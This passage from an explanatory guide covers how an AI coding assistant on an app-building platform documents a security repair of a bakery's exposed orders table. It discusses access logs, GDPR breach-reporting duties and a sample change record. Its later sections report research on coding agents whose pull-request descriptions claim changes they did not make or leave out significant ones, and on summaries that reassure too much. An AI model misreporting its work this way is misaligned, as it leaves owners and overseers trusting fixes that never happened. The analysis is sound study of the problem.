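| Sent emails checked | No | Nothing, unless the owner found strange emails |

The record should identify the key by its last four characters, because writing out the whole key would create another copy to leak.

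freeCodeCamp's *How to Fix a Leaked API Key* recommends checking the provider's usage page and logs after disabling the key. A baker can do this without technical knowledge by opening the list of sent emails and looking for any that aren't order confirmations. The assistant can help by giving the dates when the key was exposed. If the key also allowed people to read old emails, a stranger may have seen the addresses in past confirmations, and the bakery may have leaked customer data through its email account too.

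### How long the orders were open

The evidence for the orders table is in the access logs. According to Supabase's *Logging*, these record every request that reaches the database through its programming interface, along with the response, and the owner can download them as a spreadsheet. Supabase keeps them only as long as the pricing plan allows. For the login service Auth0, *Log Data Retention* lists only one day on the starter plan and 30 days on the Enterprise plan.

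The assistant should save the logs before it changes anything, because its own tests will add requests that look like a stranger's and the oldest entries may expire while it works. If saving the logs would take long, or if the owner has to do it, the assistant should close the table first and leave the logs until straight afterwards, since a tidier log doesn't justify another hour of exposure.

The logs can be hard to interpret because the owner's page and the driver's page also read the open table without signing in. The assistant has to tell their requests from a stranger's by the time, the internet address and the data requested. A request at 6 a.m. for today's deliveries probably came from the driver, but one at 2 a.m. from an unfamiliar address, asking for every order, may have come from a stranger. The logs also contain visitors' internet addresses, which can be personal data, so the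 assistant should save the logs somewhere private.

Logs that show no suspicious requests are reassuring only for the days they cover. If a database table was open for four weeks and the logs go back one week, they can't show what happened in the other three. The assistant should tell the owner this and avoid phrases like "no evidence of unauthorised access", which a non-expert will probably read as "nobody got in".

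The history of database changes usually shows when the exposure began. If the assistant created the table without protection, real orders have been exposed since the first one was placed. If the table was safe until the "Fix empty page" change, the exposure began with that change and may have lasted only hours.

### When the owner has to report a leak

For a bakery in the EU, a leak of personal data can create a legal duty with a deadline. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most duties on the "controller", which *CHAPTER I General provisions* defines as whoever determines, alone or jointly with others, the purposes and means of processing personal data. A "processor" handles the data on the controller's behalf.

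The bakery owner decided to collect addresses to deliver bread, so they are the controller under the GDPR, even if they don't know the app has a database. The platform that stores the orders is probably a processor. It is arguably also partly a controller, because its assistant designed the table, but the owner still decides whose addresses to collect and why. The GDPR doesn't cover purely personal or household activities, so an app that one family uses to share recipes would normally be exempt.

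Article 33 requires the controller to report a personal data breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible. The controller doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. But it must document the facts and effects of every breach, and what it did in response, so that the authority can check whether it followed the rules.

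Under the GDPR, a processor that becomes aware of a breach must tell the controller without undue delay. If a platform's assistant found signs that strangers had read the orders, and closed the table without telling the owner, the platform could therefore be breaking the law. The owner would also be unable to meet their own duty. The GDPR doesn't settle whether a company is "aware" of something that only its software has noticed, but a platform would be unwise to rely on that uncertainty.

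Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, a controller is aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The controller may first investigate for a short time, and the 72 hours don't run during that period.

It is less clear whether an open table counts as a breach when nobody knows if a stranger read it. The nearest example in the guidelines is a lost USB stick with unencrypted data. The controller has to report the loss even though it often can't find out whether anyone saw the data. However, the Board's reason is that the controller no longer has access to the data, whereas the bakery still has its orders. I think an owner who can't rule out that strangers copied hundreds of home addresses should ask the authority or report the leak. A needless report means some paperwork,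 but failing to make a required one can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide turnover, though a small bakery would presumably face far less.

The assistant shouldn't decide the legal question, but it can supply most of the facts for the report. The authority needs a description of the breach, the approximate numbers of people and records affected, a contact, the likely consequences, and the steps the owner has taken or plans to take. The owner can send these details in stages if some aren't ready.

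If the breach is likely to result in a high risk to the customers, Article 34 requires the owner to tell them too, in plain language, unless later measures have made that risk unlikely. Closing the table probably wouldn't be enough if a stranger already had the addresses.

These rules may become looser. The European Commission has proposed a 96-hour deadline and a focus on higher-risk incidents, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the member states' governments support both changes in the position they agreed on 21 October. This is a negotiating position, so the 72-hour rule still applies. Under the new rules, an owner would still need the facts in the change record to judge whether the risk was high.

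### What the change record should contain

A baker, a programmer and a regulator need different accounts of a repair. Technical terms such as "policy" would make the baker stop reading, and the regulator needs details that would only distract the other two.

| Reader | What they need | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | What strangers could see and for how long, what will be different now, and what the builder has to do | A short message in plain language |
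| A later developer or assistant | The code difference, the reason for it, the tests and their results, and a safe way to undo it | Notes stored with the code |
| An auditor, such as a data protection authority | The times, who or what made the change, the permission it relied on, and any overrides | A log that the assistant can't edit |

The code difference is a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code. A later assistant may never open it, so the most important reason should also be next to the rule itself. Postgres can store a comment on a policy:

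```sql
comment on policy "Staff can read orders" on orders is
'Orders hold home addresses. To give someone access, add them to staff.';
```

If a new driver sees an empty page, an assistant that inspects this rule can find both the reason for the rule and the correct fix.

### A complete record for the orders table

In this invented record, the bakery's app went online on 3 November and the assistant repaired the table on 1 December. The owner receives this message:

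> Until 9:42 this morning, anyone on the internet could read your customers' names, addresses and phone numbers. I have changed the list so that only you and your driver can see it, after signing in. Customers can order as before. The list had been open since your first order on 3 November and held 212 orders. I can't tell whether anyone copied it, because the access logs go back only seven days. Somebody opened the whole list at 2:14 a.m. on 27 November from a connection I don't recognise. Was that you or your driver? If not, you may have to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours, and I have prepared the details it will ask for. I fix problems like this without asking first, but you can change that in Settings.

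The notes for a later developer or assistant are more technical:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Problem | A visitor who had not signed in could read all 212 rows of "orders" |
| Cause | The assistant created the table on 2 November without row-level security |
| Why this was a mistake | The owner wanted customers to order without an account. Nothing in the request calls for strangers to read the orders |
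| Changes | Turned on row-level security. Created a "staff" list. Let guests add orders and staff read them. Made the "todays_deliveries" view follow the same rules. Stopped the order form from reading an order back after saving it |
| Code difference | Attached: database change 14, order form change 31 |
| Tests | All passed. A stranger got no rows from "orders" or "todays_deliveries" and could not join "staff". A guest placed an order through the real form. A staff test account saw the new order and the old ones |
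| How to undo | The restore point "Before orders repair" holds the old rules and form. Restoring the old rules would expose every address again, so repair the form or add people to "staff" instead |
| Not checked | Who read the table before 24 November. Whether the visitor on 27 November kept a copy. Whether the owner and driver can sign in on their own phones. Whether other tables are safe |

The auditor's log covers who did what, and when:

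| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Found | 1 December 2026, 09:31, by the daily database check |
| Logs saved | 09:36, covering 24 November to 1 December |
| Repaired | 09:42. Tests finished at 09:50 |
| Made by | The assistant, with its model name and version. No person reviewed the change |
| Permission | Standing permission to stop strangers from reading customers' details. On by default since the platform introduced it on 30 November. The owner has not changed it |
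| Overrides | One. On 3 November at 14:10, the owner's account chose "Publish anyway" despite a critical finding about this table. The owner gave no reason |
| Owner informed | Message sent at 09:52 and opened at 10:15 |
| Unfinished | The owner's answer about 27 November, and the decision about notifying the authority |

An assistant would be most likely to leave out the "Not checked" row, because it makes the work look incomplete. But without it, a reader would probably assume the assistant had checked the whole app and found no sign of a leak.

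The override doesn't mean the owner knew of a breach, since the table held no orders yet. The entry is more embarrassing for the platform, whose check found the flaw four weeks before anyone repaired it. A platform might prefer to leave such an entry out, which is a good reason to let the owner download the full log.

### When the description doesn't match the change

A record is useful only if it is accurate, and coding agents sometimes describe changes they didn't make. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) studied 23,247 pull requests by five AI agents. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes with a description for the reviewer. The researchers scored how well each description matched the code, and 406 (1.7%) clearly didn't match. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

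The true rate is probably somewhat higher. On 600 pull requests that the researchers had labelled by hand, their scoring found only 55% of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of those it flagged were false alarms. Correcting for both would give a rate of a little over 2%, though the 600 were not a simple random sample. The scoring was also crude. It used measures such as the length of the description relative to the amount of changed code, so it could miss a description saying that a change closed access to a table when the code opened it.

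The types of mismatch matter more for the bakery than the overall rate. Gong and colleagues classified 432 partial or clear mismatches by hand. In 45.4% of them, the description included changes that weren't in the code, and in 22.0% it left out significant changes. An example of the first type at the bakery would be the message "I have closed the orders table" when the table is still open. That is worse than no message, because the owner stops worrying about the table.

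People accepted 28.3% of the pull requests whose descriptions clearly didn't match the code, compared with 80.0% of the others. The study can't show that the descriptions caused the rejections. Unlike the baker, though, a reviewer can compare the description with the code.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) is more encouraging. It uses two language models trained on code to compare the meaning of descriptions with that of the code changes. Agents' descriptions scored slightly higher than people's on both models (0.94 against 0.93, and 0.83 against 0.78), and the paper concludes that they generally fit the changes. But a high similarity score doesn't show that a description is accurate. "Strangers can read orders" and "strangers can't read orders" would probably get similar scores because they are about the same thing.

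Both results are consistent with most descriptions being sound and a few being badly wrong. Gong and colleagues recommend checking descriptions automatically before anyone reads them. For security repairs, the platform can go further by filling in the times, code changes and test results itself, so that the assistant writes only the explanation. The assistant should be able to send "I have closed the list" only after the stranger's test has returned no orders.

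### Summaries that reassure too much

Even an accurate summary can mislead. "Fixed 12 security issues. Your app is now protected" might be true of the bakery's database, but the owner wouldn't learn that somebody may have copied the orders or that the old email key still works.

Bolt.new promotes its security agent as "No report to read". The builder gets a short list of the fixes and a score for how much risk the agent removed. A short list is about right for the baker, but the score is less helpful. Bolt.new's announcement doesn't explain how the score is calculated, and the owner can't act on it. If the score were 95%, the remaining 5% of the risk could be the email key. A score for the app's current state also can't show how long the orders were open before the repair.

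Lovable's Security view shows the builder the evidence for each finding, which would also help a later developer. Companies on its Business and Enterprise plans can export security data from all their projects for audits, but builders on smaller plans don't get that central view.

Lovable also offers a public "Trust center" page, where an app's owner can show customers and investors how the app is protected. Lovable publishes facts that it observes about the live app, and the app's code can't change them. This is a good principle for a change record too, because the record then doesn't depend on the assistant's account of its own work. Lovable describes the page as "informational, not a certification", though some customers will surely take it as one. The page would also be a poor place to learn about a past leak, because it describes the live app's protections. The day after the repair,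 the bakery's page could look fine even though a customer's address had been public for four weeks.

### Reporting many small fixes

If an assistant messaged the baker about every package update, the baker would soon learn to ignore its messages, including the one about the orders. Replit limits its emails about vulnerable packages to one per workspace for each new vulnerability, however many projects it affects. People can also choose a minimum severity for these emails.

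Grouping similar fixes is a good idea, but the assistant should message the owner immediately if the owner has to do something, if customers or staff will notice a difference, or if private data may have leaked. It can put the rest in a monthly summary, such as "I updated nine packages this month. Nothing changes for you or your customers." Severity is the wrong way to decide which fixes go in which group, because a critical package update may need nothing from the baker, while a lower-rated problem may need a new key. Every fix still gets its own entry in the record, in case an update later turns out to have broken something.

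Unfinished jobs need more than a message in the owner's inbox, which can get buried before the problem is fixed. The notice "Your old email key still works" should stay at the top of the project until the key stops working. If the owner hasn't answered the question about 27 November by the evening, the platform should try a text message or a phone call, since the 72-hour period may already have started.
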